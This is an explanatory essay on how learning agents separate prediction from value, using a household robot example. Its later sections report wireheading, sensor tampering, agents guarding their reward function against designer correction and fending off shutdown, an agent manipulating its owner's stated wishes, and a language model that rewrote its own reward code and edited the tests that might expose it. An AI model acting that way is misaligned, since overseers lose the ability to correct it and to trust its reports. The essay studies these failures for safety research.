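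### Learning only where the reward is

The robot learns about the places it visits, and its values determine where it goes. Suppose the kitchen door and the study door are each open half the time. The robot earns rewards in the kitchen and none in the study, so after a year it has visited the kitchen door 900 times and the study door nine times. After n visits, the typical error in its estimate of how often a door is open is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or about 0.017 for the kitchen and 0.17 for the study. The learning rule is the same for both doors, but the error is ten times larger for the study because the robot rarely goes where it earns no rewards.

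Reward can also push the errors in one direction. Suppose the near dock is free 80 per cent of the time and the robot can't check it from a distance. As before, the robot earns 10 for finding the near dock free, −4 for finding it occupied, and 4 for using the far dock. The near dock is worth 7.2 on average, so it is the better choice. But the robot has a 4 per cent chance of finding it occupied on its first two visits. If it judges by those visits alone, it will use the far dock from then on and never discover the mistake. An agent that always follows reward therefore tends to keep its underestimates, as in Byrnes's account of fear, and to correct its overestimates, because it goes back to the places it overrates.

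He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found a related pattern in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. They trained dozens of copies on three games: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and Breakout. The less likely a copy was to choose a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the rewards from that sequence. In the first two games, models from early in training also made large errors in evaluating the better strategies that the same copy found later. This limits how much the program can improve by planning, because its search won't find a good plan if the model gives that plan a low score.

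MuZero partly avoids the problem by using a learned policy to guide its simulations towards moves like those in the training data. When He and colleagues made the program search without this policy, planning failed completely in two of the three games. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data, however, because MuZero's model also has an unusual training target that could cause some of the errors.

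One remedy is to let the agent explore before it has any task rewards, for example with a curiosity bonus. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a method called VISR, which learns a set of skills without seeing the rewards of later tasks. When a task arrives, the agent needs only brief experience of the task's reward to estimate how much each learned feature matters, and can then choose among the skills it already has. This reduces the bias, but the robot can't clean tables while it maps the study, and it will never have time to look at everything.

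### Motivated reasoning

People also avoid unwelcome facts or explain them away. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggests that this happens when reinforcement learning acts on mental processes that should respond only to evidence.

If someone goes to Lion Country and a lion mauls them, they should become less likely to make that plan again, but their vision should not learn in the same way. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual system that learned from reward would stop recognising lions, and the person would fail to avoid the next one. Alexander concludes that the brain trains some of its parts on how things turn out and others on accuracy.

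Some activities involve both perception and action. Turning to look at something is an action, but its purpose is to find out what is true. Alexander thinks most people would turn to look at a yellowish blob at the edge of their vision. Yet people who suspect that they are behind on their taxes often dread opening their budgeting program, and their finances get worse. He speculates that the brain handles unfamiliar matters such as taxes and politics partly with circuits that reward can train. If the brain used only those circuits for such matters, a person could learn to believe that the taxes were done, despite letters to the contrary. Even a 5 per cent contribution from them might be enough for the person to learn not to check.

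The avoidance has a simpler explanation, since opening a program is an ordinary action. Suppose the robot's designer subtracts 3 from its reward whenever the camera sees a spill, and there is a spill on one day in five. Checking the floor then lowers the robot's reward by 0.6 on average, so it will learn to point its camera elsewhere. Its world model can still correctly predict a 20 per cent chance of a spill. Alexander's other examples, such as making excuses and deciding how much weight to give an awkward fact, are harder to explain this way because reward would be changing the belief itself.

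In Byrnes's theory of the brain, value can influence what a person thinks only within limits. Thoughts combine constraints and choices. The constraints come mainly from learning to predict the senses, and reinforcement learning guides the choices. When there is no cat on his desk, Byrnes can't think that he is looking at one there, however much he might like to. He can imagine a cat, but that is a different thought. Within the constraints, he can recall a memory, make a plan or daydream, and value influences which he does.

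If this is right, the constraints should be strongest where evidence keeps arriving. Someone facing a lion can't ignore what they see, but someone with a comfortable belief about last year's taxes sees nothing that contradicts it. Motivated reasoning should then be most common where people have to look for the evidence, which fits Alexander's examples. Both writers argue from everyday cases and introspection, so the account is plausible but still needs testing.

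### Modelling only what affects reward

Even with perfect data, an agent with limited memory has to leave something out of its model. MuZero can leave out anything that doesn't help it predict rewards and choose moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

- Representation turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers.
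- Dynamics takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- Prediction takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a suggestion of which moves to try.

During training, MuZero runs its model five steps ahead. It compares the predicted rewards and values with the rewards it received and with estimates from its own search, and the suggested moves with those the search preferred. The training score doesn't depend on whether the hidden state contains enough information to redraw the screen. MuZero still matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, even though AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn a model. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games.

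Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain what such a model has to get right. When an agent plans, it repeatedly calculates

expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they always give the same result for this calculation, though they may differ in every other way.

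Suppose the robot's dock is in the bedroom, and the curtains are open on 70 per cent of the robot's trips there. Charging is worth 2 whether they are open or closed. Without discounting, an accurate model gives a trip a value of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2. A model that wrongly puts the chance of open curtains at 10 per cent gives the same value, 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2. So does a model that merges the two states into one, "in the bedroom". All three models are value equivalent for charging, and the merged one takes the least memory.

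Now the owner changes the goal. The robot earns 5 for closing the curtains if it finds them open, and nothing for charging. It could do another errand for 2 instead.

| Model | Value of the trip for charging | Value of the trip for the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Open 70 per cent of the time (true) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Open 10 per cent of the time | 2 | 0.5 |
| One merged state | 2 | Cannot be calculated |

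The robot goes to the bedroom with the true model but wrongly chooses the errand with the 10 per cent model. With the merged model, it has to start learning about the curtains in a room it may have visited hundreds of times.

Training on both goals from the start would have prevented this. If p is the chance of open curtains, the model would have had to satisfy 5p = 3.5, so p could only be 0.7. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent, until only the true one is left (provided the agent can represent it). In a finite world, identifying the true model takes as many independent value functions as there are states, and policies that together cover every action.

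An agent that plans for only a few goals can use a much simpler model if it leaves out details that don't affect those goals. In Grimm and colleagues' experiments on small tasks, agents did better with value-equivalent models, which only have to produce the right value estimates for planning, than with models trained to predict the next state. The advantage was greatest when the models had to be very small.

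### Finding a world model inside the values

An agent with no explicit model can still learn a lot about the world if it has enough goals. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) extracted world models from agents that had learned only values.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the dock, γ is 0.9, and the kitchen and the study are both three steps from the dock. Both rooms then have a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73, so you can't tell from the robot's values which room a left turn leads to. If the robot also has a goal one step from the kitchen and five from the study, the rooms' values for that goal are 0.9 and about 0.59, and you can tell from the value of turning left which room the turn leads to.

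Letcher and colleagues adjust a candidate model until it is consistent with the agent's values for all of the agent's goals. In a simulated building with four rooms, one goal was enough to get an almost perfect model when movement was predictable. It took four goals when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent sometimes teleported. They also trained a simulated arm only to reach positions, and the model they extracted was good enough to plan for a different kind of goal, reaching a certain speed.

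This complements Richens and colleagues' theorem, which recovers a model from an agent's choices. Here too, an engineer might have to change many stored values to correct one fact about the kitchen.

### What reconstruction adds

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested how well MuZero generalizes to new goals. After training on 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, it succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time on those tasks but only 17.7 per cent of the time on new ones. They then added a loss for reconstructing the camera image, so that the hidden state had to keep more of what was in view. This barely changed success on new tasks, which rose to 18.5 per cent. With ten training tasks instead of 45, adding the loss slightly lowered success on new tasks, from 26.5 to 25 per cent.

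The same addition did help when the goal stayed the same and the surroundings changed. It raised MuZero's average score on unseen levels of 16 video games from 0.50 to 0.57, where 1 is the maximum. In one game, the hidden state predicted five steps ahead still contained the character's exact position with reconstruction, but not without it.

So missing detail doesn't fully explain why MuZero did badly on new goals. Anand and colleagues suggest that too much of its data came from the training tasks, which is the same problem as the unvisited study. The arm also had to discover what each new task rewarded, whereas the robot's owner told the robot about the curtains. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that adding reconstruction made MuZero's model slightly more accurate but didn't noticeably change the program's behavior.

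DreamerV3 depends much more on reconstruction. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, gave it separate networks for the world model, the critic and the actor. The world model compresses each observation into a summary, predicts the next summary and the reward, and reconstructs the observation. The actor and critic learn from sequences the world model generates. Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, including finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

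Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals mattered by stopping either reconstruction or the prediction of reward and value from shaping the summaries. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on reconstruction. An earlier version of the program, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), also performed worse on 51 of 55 games without the training signal from the images.

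If the household robot used DreamerV3, it would have to reconstruct its view of the bedroom from its summary, so leaving out the curtains would count as an error. If it were later rewarded for closing them, a new critic could learn the task using the existing model. Prediction and value aren't completely separate, because predicting rewards also helps to train the model, but the model depends much less on the old goal than MuZero's does.

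Reconstruction also favours some information over the rest, though. A flickering television fills much of the camera image and the dock's charging light only a few pixels, so a model that reduces pixel errors may keep the television and lose the light. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, created this kind of problem by putting four slowly changing quantities into images along with a prominent distraction. A DreamerV3-style model also had to predict either a single value based on the quantities or all four of them. When it predicted the single value, a simple test recovered only 10 per cent of the variation in the four quantities from the model's internal state, compared with 76.5 per cent when it predicted all four.

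With each additional independent prediction, the model retained one more quantity. When the quantities were easy to see in every image, reconstruction alone preserved them. A designer who trains a model purely on prediction therefore still influences what it retains by choosing what it has to predict.

The robot also has to connect what it remembers to its new reward. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) notes that current models have to learn a new reward predictor to do this, which is Byrnes's interface problem. It adds labelled quantities, such as a player's coordinates, to a DreamerV3 model. If one of those quantities recorded whether the curtains were open, the owner could write the new reward directly. This works only for goals that someone can express with the available labels.

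*World Action Planner* (2026) instead uses a model trained on images and text to judge from a final image whether the robot has completed its task. Its mathematical analysis favours a shared world model when there are many tasks, mainly because the planner can score any of them on demand. Copying demonstrations works better when there are few tasks and the environment is large.

### Preferences written as predictions

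The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed active inference, a theory in which prediction and valuation are not different jobs. It belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing, in which the brain tries to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and what it senses. The brain can revise a prediction to match the world, or act to make the prediction come true. According to active inference, a hungry rat presses a lever for food because it predicts that it will not be hungry.

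A quantity called precision, which works like a weight in an average, determines whether a prediction is revised to fit the evidence. Suppose the robot predicts a charge of 80 per cent and its gauge reads 12. With equal weights, the new estimate is 46. If the prediction has 99 per cent of the weight, the estimate stays at about 79. A prediction this precise works like a set point, because the robot has to remove the remaining mismatch by driving to the dock.

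Critics reply that the easiest way to avoid surprises is to sit in a dark room, where a prediction of darkness is always correct. The household robot could park facing a blank wall. The usual defence is that animals have built-in "optimistic" predictions, such as that their stomachs will be full. As an animal in the dark room gets hungrier, this prediction becomes more wrong, and the animal can make it true only by leaving to eat.

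This answers the objection but makes learning harder to explain. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum discuss an example from the philosopher Colin Klein. Someone who predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must keep the prediction through a long thirst, even though going without water is evidence against it, or it would stop motivating them. But they should abandon it if they learn that the water is contaminated. The prediction would need an enormous number of built-in exceptions to cover every such case.

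### Expected free energy

In 2015, Friston and colleagues introduced a version of the theory that compares plans. For each plan π, the agent calculates the expected free energy G, and it favours plans with a low G. One standard way of writing it is

G(π) = −E[ln P(o | C)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

Here E is an average over the observations o that the agent expects if it follows the plan. C stores the agent's preferences as probabilities, so a preferred observation has a high P(o | C) and adds little to G. The second term is the information the agent expects to gain, where KL measures how far an observation would move the agent's beliefs Q about the hidden state s of the world. Junker and colleagues group the terms differently and describe the same quantity as risk plus expected ambiguity.

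Suppose the robot's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to ending up charged and 0.1 to ending up flat. It can stay in a dark cupboard and go flat, try a near dock that works with probability 0.8, or use a far dock that always works.

| Plan | Cost from preferences | Information gained | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the cupboard | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Try the near dock | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Use the far dock | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

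The robot doesn't choose the dark cupboard, which is perfectly predictable but has by far the worst score. More surprisingly, it chooses the near dock, despite a 20 per cent risk of going flat there, because it would learn whether the dock works. If the designer raises the preference for being charged to 0.99, the near dock scores 0.43 and the far dock 0.01, and the robot chooses the far dock, which is safe.

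The information term also differs from the value of information, which is zero unless an observation could change the agent's choice. The information term can give the robot credit for learning something useless. For example, if the robot's model treated each random picture on the hallway screen as a fact about the world, looking at the screen would score extremely well.

### Whether this removes desires or renames them

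The philosopher Andy Clark defends the more radical interpretation. In *Beyond desire?*, he argues that desires emerge from webs of prior beliefs, so predictive processing can account for them without adding a separate kind of mental state.

In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object that a single state can't be a belief and a desire at the same time. The more weight an agent gives a prediction, the less it gives the evidence. In the battery example, a prediction strong enough to send the robot to the dock also makes it estimate its charge at 79 per cent when the gauge reads 12. But people reaching for a cup seem able to want their hand to be at the cup while seeing where their hand is, and they correct the movement if something disturbs it.

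Yon and colleagues also pointed to addiction, in which people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. A theory with separate beliefs and desires can easily describe this. They allowed that versions of the predictive theory that include predictions about the future might restore the distinction between beliefs and desires, but said that theorists had not done so.

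Junker and colleagues argue that the 2015 version had already taken it. In its standard models, table A stores what the agent expects to observe in each state, B stores how its plans change the state, and C stores its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers to see red and explores a place where everything is blue. It updates A to expect blue, but C doesn't change, so it still prefers red. By Hume's standard, it has a belief and a desire.

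Supporters of active inference can reply that C is also a set of prior beliefs, because its entries are probabilities and Bayesian statistics counts any probability distribution as a belief. But this is a point about vocabulary. The distinction between prediction and value depends on how the agent uses the numbers, and it uses those in C to rank plans.

The distinction would disappear if evidence changed all three tables in the same way. Sajid and colleagues came close to this in 2021 with agents that learned to prefer whatever they observed most often. In one simulation, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to someone who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that spaghetti must be their favourite, and eats it for the rest of their life. But people can dislike a dish after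 one bite, however often they have ordered it. For now, active inference still seems to include desires under another name, at least in the versions that can plan.

### Which kind of separation fails

Value-selected data is a problem even when the functions and modules are fully separate. Engineers could put the robot's world model and motivational controller on different chips and train them on different signals, and the robot would still know little about the study. They could install a new reward function without changing the model, but the robot would have to pursue it with knowledge gathered for the old one. Motivated reasoning can begin to merge the two functions themselves. If reward changed how strongly the robot updated on its gauge reading, its estimate of its charge would partly reflect what it wanted.

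Value equivalence prevents prediction and value from being separate modules in agents like MuZero. The model may be a separate part of the code, but the rewards it was trained on determined what it represents, so an engineer can't simply attach new ones. Prediction and value are still distinct functions, since He and colleagues could compare MuZero's predictions with what happened in the games. DreamerV3 comes closer to having separate modules, but it models many details it may never need.

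Active inference directly challenges functional separation. The challenge succeeds only if a single set of predictions can explain both how agents learn what is true and how they learn what is worth having. Nobody has yet shown this. In the versions with a separate table of preferences, a designer can raise the robot's preference for being charged from 0.9 to 0.99 without changing its predictions about the docks.

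## What the learning agent ends up optimising

If we raise the robot's preference for a full battery, it could satisfy that preference by driving to the dock or by making its gauge read full. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a way to send current into the pleasure centres of their brains, and the rats became so attached to it that they neglected food and sleep. Researchers call the equivalent in machines wireheading, where an agent acts on its reward signal, or on the sensors behind it, instead of on the world they are meant to measure. Whether a trained agent would do this depends on which quantity its decisions maximise, and there are several candidates.

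### One plan, four verdicts

Suppose the robot reads its charge through an optical sensor, and a strip of tape over the sensor makes the gauge read 100 per cent. Every minute, the robot receives the gauge reading as its reward, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. Its battery is at 12 per cent, and it is comparing two plans for the next ten minutes.

| What scores the plan | Cover the sensor and keep wiping | Drive to the dock |
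|---|---|---|
| The reward signal received | 10 | 1.2 |
| The reward function applied to the predicted charge | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| The learned value function, before any experience with tape | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| What the designer wanted | Bad: the battery is nearly flat | Good |

The reward signal is higher with the tape because the covered gauge reads full for all ten minutes. The reward function can give the tape a low score if the robot applies it to the charge its world model predicts, which falls to 2 per cent with or without the tape. If the designer had told the robot to apply the function to the predicted gauge reading, the tape would score 10 again.

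Which option has the higher value under the value function depends on the robot's history. A robot whose sensor has never been covered has learned the value of ten more minutes of wiping at this charge, but has no experience to indicate that tape would change it. If a sticker then falls on the sensor by accident and stays there for ten minutes, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the value of having the sensor covered from 0.7 to about 5.3. From then on, the tape has the higher value under the value function too.

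No part of the robot calculates what the designer wanted. The other three are stand-ins for it, and they can fail in different ways. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when the reward favours something the designer didn't want. Goal misgeneralisation happens when the reward is right but the robot has learned to pursue something else.

### The delusion box

The earliest formal arguments concern agents that maximise the signal they receive. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and changes the agent's observations in any way the agent chooses, of which tape on a sensor is a crude version. Their agents are idealised learners with unlimited computing power, so the results describe how an agent should act under each goal, but not whether a real machine could work it out.

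An agent that maximises reward programs the box to show it the highest possible reward, which is 1. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If its average reward without the box is r, it will use the box at the latest when the probability that there is one exceeds

1 / (2 − r)

The threshold is about 67 per cent for an agent that normally gets 0.5. It rises to about 91 per cent for one that normally gets 0.9, because that agent has less to gain.

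Ring and Orseau also considered three agents without a reward signal. The first has a goal defined by its observations, such as seeing a clean table, and it uses the box to show itself whatever satisfies the goal. The second tries to predict its observations, so it uses the box to make them easy to predict, much like the agent in the dark room. The third tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It avoids relying on the box because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. It is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designer intended, but its goal doesn't include practical tasks such as wiping tables.

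The reward-maximising agent stays active once it has the box. Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code, and considered a simple case in which the only alternative to the original program is one that always receives zero reward. The agent can then get full reward for as long as its code remains intact, so its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can still see the world, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can leave its other observations alone. The household robot would likewise have a reason to stop anyone from peeling off the tape.

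### Judging the future by present values

Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent in *Learning What to Value* (2011). *Value learning* summarises his objection to plain reinforcement learning, which is that maximising a particular reward can diverge from maximising what people value. His alternative, the observation-utility agent, has a function U that scores whole histories of actions and observations. It chooses the action with the highest value of

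Σ P(h | action) × U(h)

where the sum runs over every possible history h. The agent doesn't ask what number it will receive after taping the sensor. It asks how its present function scores a history in which it tapes the sensor and then sees a full gauge. Because the history includes the taping, U can give it a low score.

The designer still has to write a reward function that gets the agent to do the intended task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a function exists whenever some fixed plan reliably does the task, because the function can reward the agent for following that plan. But a designer who knew the plan could program it directly. A useful function would reward success however the agent achieved it, and that is much harder to write.

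Dewey also described an agent that is unsure which utility function is right and learns about it from experience. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that this agent scores each possible future with the beliefs about value that it would hold if that future came to pass:

Σ P(h | action) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

This creates another loophole. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its owner wants a clean table, worth 5, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the owner wants it to stay in its dock, worth 10. Cleaning has an expected value of 4.5 and staying put has 1. But the robot could bump into the owner's ankles until the owner shouts at it to stay in its dock. If the shout would make it 95 per cent sure that the owner wants this, staying put would then have an expected value of 9.5, so the robot would pester the owner into wanting something easy. To prevent this, its learning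 rule would have to treat a shout the robot had provoked as poor evidence of what the owner wants.

People also seem to judge changes to their beliefs by their present values, at least some of the time. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI*, Byrnes imagines a supervillain who threatens to blow up the moon. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't respond by making themselves believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they judge that future by their present values, and it has no moon. One reply was that humans deceive themselves like this all the time. Both can be true, since the argument applies to people who foresee the self-deception, and motivated reasoning may work mostly when they don't.

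### Changing the function and fooling it

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. It can change the program that computes the reward, or it can give that program false information, for example by covering a sensor. The distinction matters because a defence against one doesn't stop the other.

They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's actions through the state of the world to its rewards. The agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. For the robot, the relevant paths are:

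- action → battery charge → gauge reading → reward
- action → reward program → reward
- action → sensor → gauge reading → reward

The designer wants the robot to use only the path through the battery. A path missing from the diagrams rules out a motive, but the presence of a path doesn't prove that the motive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with the program in a small grid world. The agent is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The mistake is corrected when the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

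| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| It scores the future with its current function, and expects a new function to change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It scores the future with its current function, and ignores how a new function would change its later actions | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

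At time k, an ordinary agent adds up R(state; function at time t) over each later time t. The other two agents add up R(state; function at time k) instead, so they gain nothing by tampering with the function. But if an agent that scores the future this way expects to obey whatever function it has later, it has a reason to protect its current one, even from the designer's corrections.

The proofs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption could fail if other people or machines can read the function. An agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

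The robot may still tape its sensor if its current reward function takes the gauge reading as input. It has less incentive to do this when it also uses the gauge to decide when to charge, because with the sensor taped it could not tell how much charge it had left. It has more incentive when it has a second gauge for its own use and the reward program reads only the first.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed avoiding the delusion box by computing value from the agent's model of the world. The robot knows that it applied the tape, so it believes the battery is nearly flat, and the value computed from that belief is low. The model might be wrong, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler and more serious problems, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

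A more difficult problem, and another case of the interface problem, is how to connect the reward function to the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90 per cent confident in one of two states. One version of its predictive model might encode this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. Everitt and colleagues conclude that they can remove the incentive to tamper under reasonable assumptions, but that someone still has to specify a good reward.

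### Whether the reward is the number or the thing

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent can't learn from its rewards alone what they are about. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Likewise, the robot could equally conclude that it gets reward for charge or for a high gauge reading.

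The agent can test what determines its reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will discard the explanation its designers had in mind. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile, and that glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens.

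In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for its reward.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of testing them.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers prefer.
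4. Testing is cheap.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would give it secure control of its reward.
6. A much more capable agent beats a less capable one in a contest it can win.

The last two make the problem catastrophic rather than a nuisance. If people will notice the covered camera and switch the agent off, the agent also needs to keep them away. It can always use more energy to make its reward slightly safer. For example, a defence against comets would be an improvement by its standards if it raised the probability of permanent reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. The agent would therefore compete with people for some of the energy they need to grow food.

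The assumptions don't always hold. Cohen thinks a chess program would violate the third assumption, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than an explanation that includes planet Earth and a computer running a chess game, and moving pawns is a poor way to test which explanation is right. He has also designed an agent that violates the second.

The fourth assumption is weaker when the agent plans over a short horizon. Suppose the robot normally earns 0.8 a minute and would earn 1 with the sensor covered with tape. It gives a 1 per cent chance to the idea that the gauge reading is what counts, and testing the idea would lose it 0.8 of reward. Over N minutes, the expected gain from testing is 0.01 × 0.2 × N, which exceeds the loss once N is more than 400. A robot that plans for the next day would therefore try the tape, but one that plans for the next ten minutes would not.

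The interviewers suggested showing the agent some covered readings in training and marking them as mistakes. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer explanation, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the "mistake" button. Enough complications of this kind might make the unwanted explanation too complex for the agent to consider, and he thought this was worth exploring.

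The argument is strong for an agent that meets its assumptions. Whether training produces such an agent is a separate question.

### Reward as a tool for shaping the agent

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a learning agent usually won't end up optimising its reward. In many forms of reinforcement learning, the network that chooses actions never receives the reward as an observation. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's connections, so that whatever computation led to it has more influence next time. If a robot gets reward for picking up litter, training might strengthen a circuit that reaches for litter when litter is in view. The robot can learn this without representing the reward or wanting it.

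On this account, a high reward for taping over the sensor can't strengthen the robot's tendency to do so unless the robot tries it during training. Once the robot cares about having clean tables, it has a reason not to try.

The hosts of Hear This Idea put a related argument to Cohen using an analogy with dog breeding. If someone chose the dog that did best at a task from a litter of ten, bred from it, and repeated this for generations, the dogs would become good at the task without ever learning that anyone was selecting them.

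Cohen replied that an agent playing one unfamiliar video game after another can't rely on a habit from training, because each game rewards something different. It has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it may then find a way to interfere with that observation. He also thought it would take very strong evidence to show that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

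The first reply is convincing for agents that must discover new goals while they work, but less so for a robot that does the same few chores every day. The second confuses being good at producing an outcome with having a concept of it. Evolution made animals very good at leaving descendants long before any animal had that concept. Turner's argument also has a gap, because many agents contain a part that learns about reward directly. A critic is trained on reward, and an agent like MuZero predicts reward and uses the prediction to plan.

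Good behaviour in training isn't enough to show what an agent has learned to optimise. An agent that wants reward would score highly, but so would one that expects a high score to help it get something else, or one with habits that happen to suit the training tasks. These agents would behave differently in unusual situations. For example, a developer could credibly offer a large reward for an obviously harmful action. An agent that wants reward would take the offer, while one that wants to stay in use might refuse because accepting would reveal a fault.

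### Why a planner may refuse a reward

*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that plan, but for a different reason. Its example is a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, yet many people never take it because they don't want to become addicted. They judge the plan with their learned values, and the reward function evaluates it only if they carry it out. Some people who are already addicted take a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant or blocks the effect of opioids, which amounts to editing their reward function to match their values.

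Acting on learned values rather than the reward function helps when those values are better than the reward function and does harm when they are worse. If an agent's values wrongly favour copying itself onto the internet, the reward function can penalise the copying only afterwards, when the correction is too late to matter.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes tells a fable about an agent that plans according to its desires while a little demon in its head edits those desires. The demon stands for the learning rule that corrects values after each reward. It doesn't understand the world, so it adjusts the value of whatever the agent is thinking about. Together, the agent and demon behave more and more like a reward maximiser, but the agent itself need not care about reward at all. It may even want to get rid of the demon, which could erase the agent's desires.

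Learning could also give the agent a desire for reward itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, in which the agent wants more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive and hardly anyone has the strong one. One reason the strong drive is rare is that, if credit goes to whatever the agent was thinking just before an unexpected reward, the robot's thought of the dock will get more credit than its thought of the reward. Another is that the first good predictor tends to stop later ones from gaining value. Once the thought of the dock accurately predicts the reward, no prediction error remains to give value to the thought of the reward signal. Similarly, Kamin's rats learned nothing about a second cue when the first already predicted the outcome.

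One objection to Byrnes is that plenty of people do take the drug. A single experience can change the value function, as with the sticker on the robot's sensor, and an agent that explores widely will have many such experiences. Byrnes doesn't dispute this. He and Cohen disagree mainly about how far the learning will have gone when the agent becomes able to protect its own values, and less about where the learning leads. Before that point, the designer has to worry about whatever the agent has learned so far. If the learning continues for long enough, errors in the reward become the main concern.

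### What trained agents have done

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation used the video game CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

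In another of their games, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents collected far more than they could use. The agents had apparently come to value keys for their own sake, though keys had been useful only for opening chests. These were small networks trained on only one game, so the experiments show that this failure is possible, but not how common it is in modern systems.

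Language models offer a closer test of wireheading because they can read and edit the programs that score them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks where it could cheat, first by flattery and later by altering a checklist. They then gave it a task with access to the code for its own reward. It rewrote the reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14 per cent), and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A model with only ordinary training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 attempts. The first model had not been trained to edit its reward, so the tendency must have generalised from the milder cheating.

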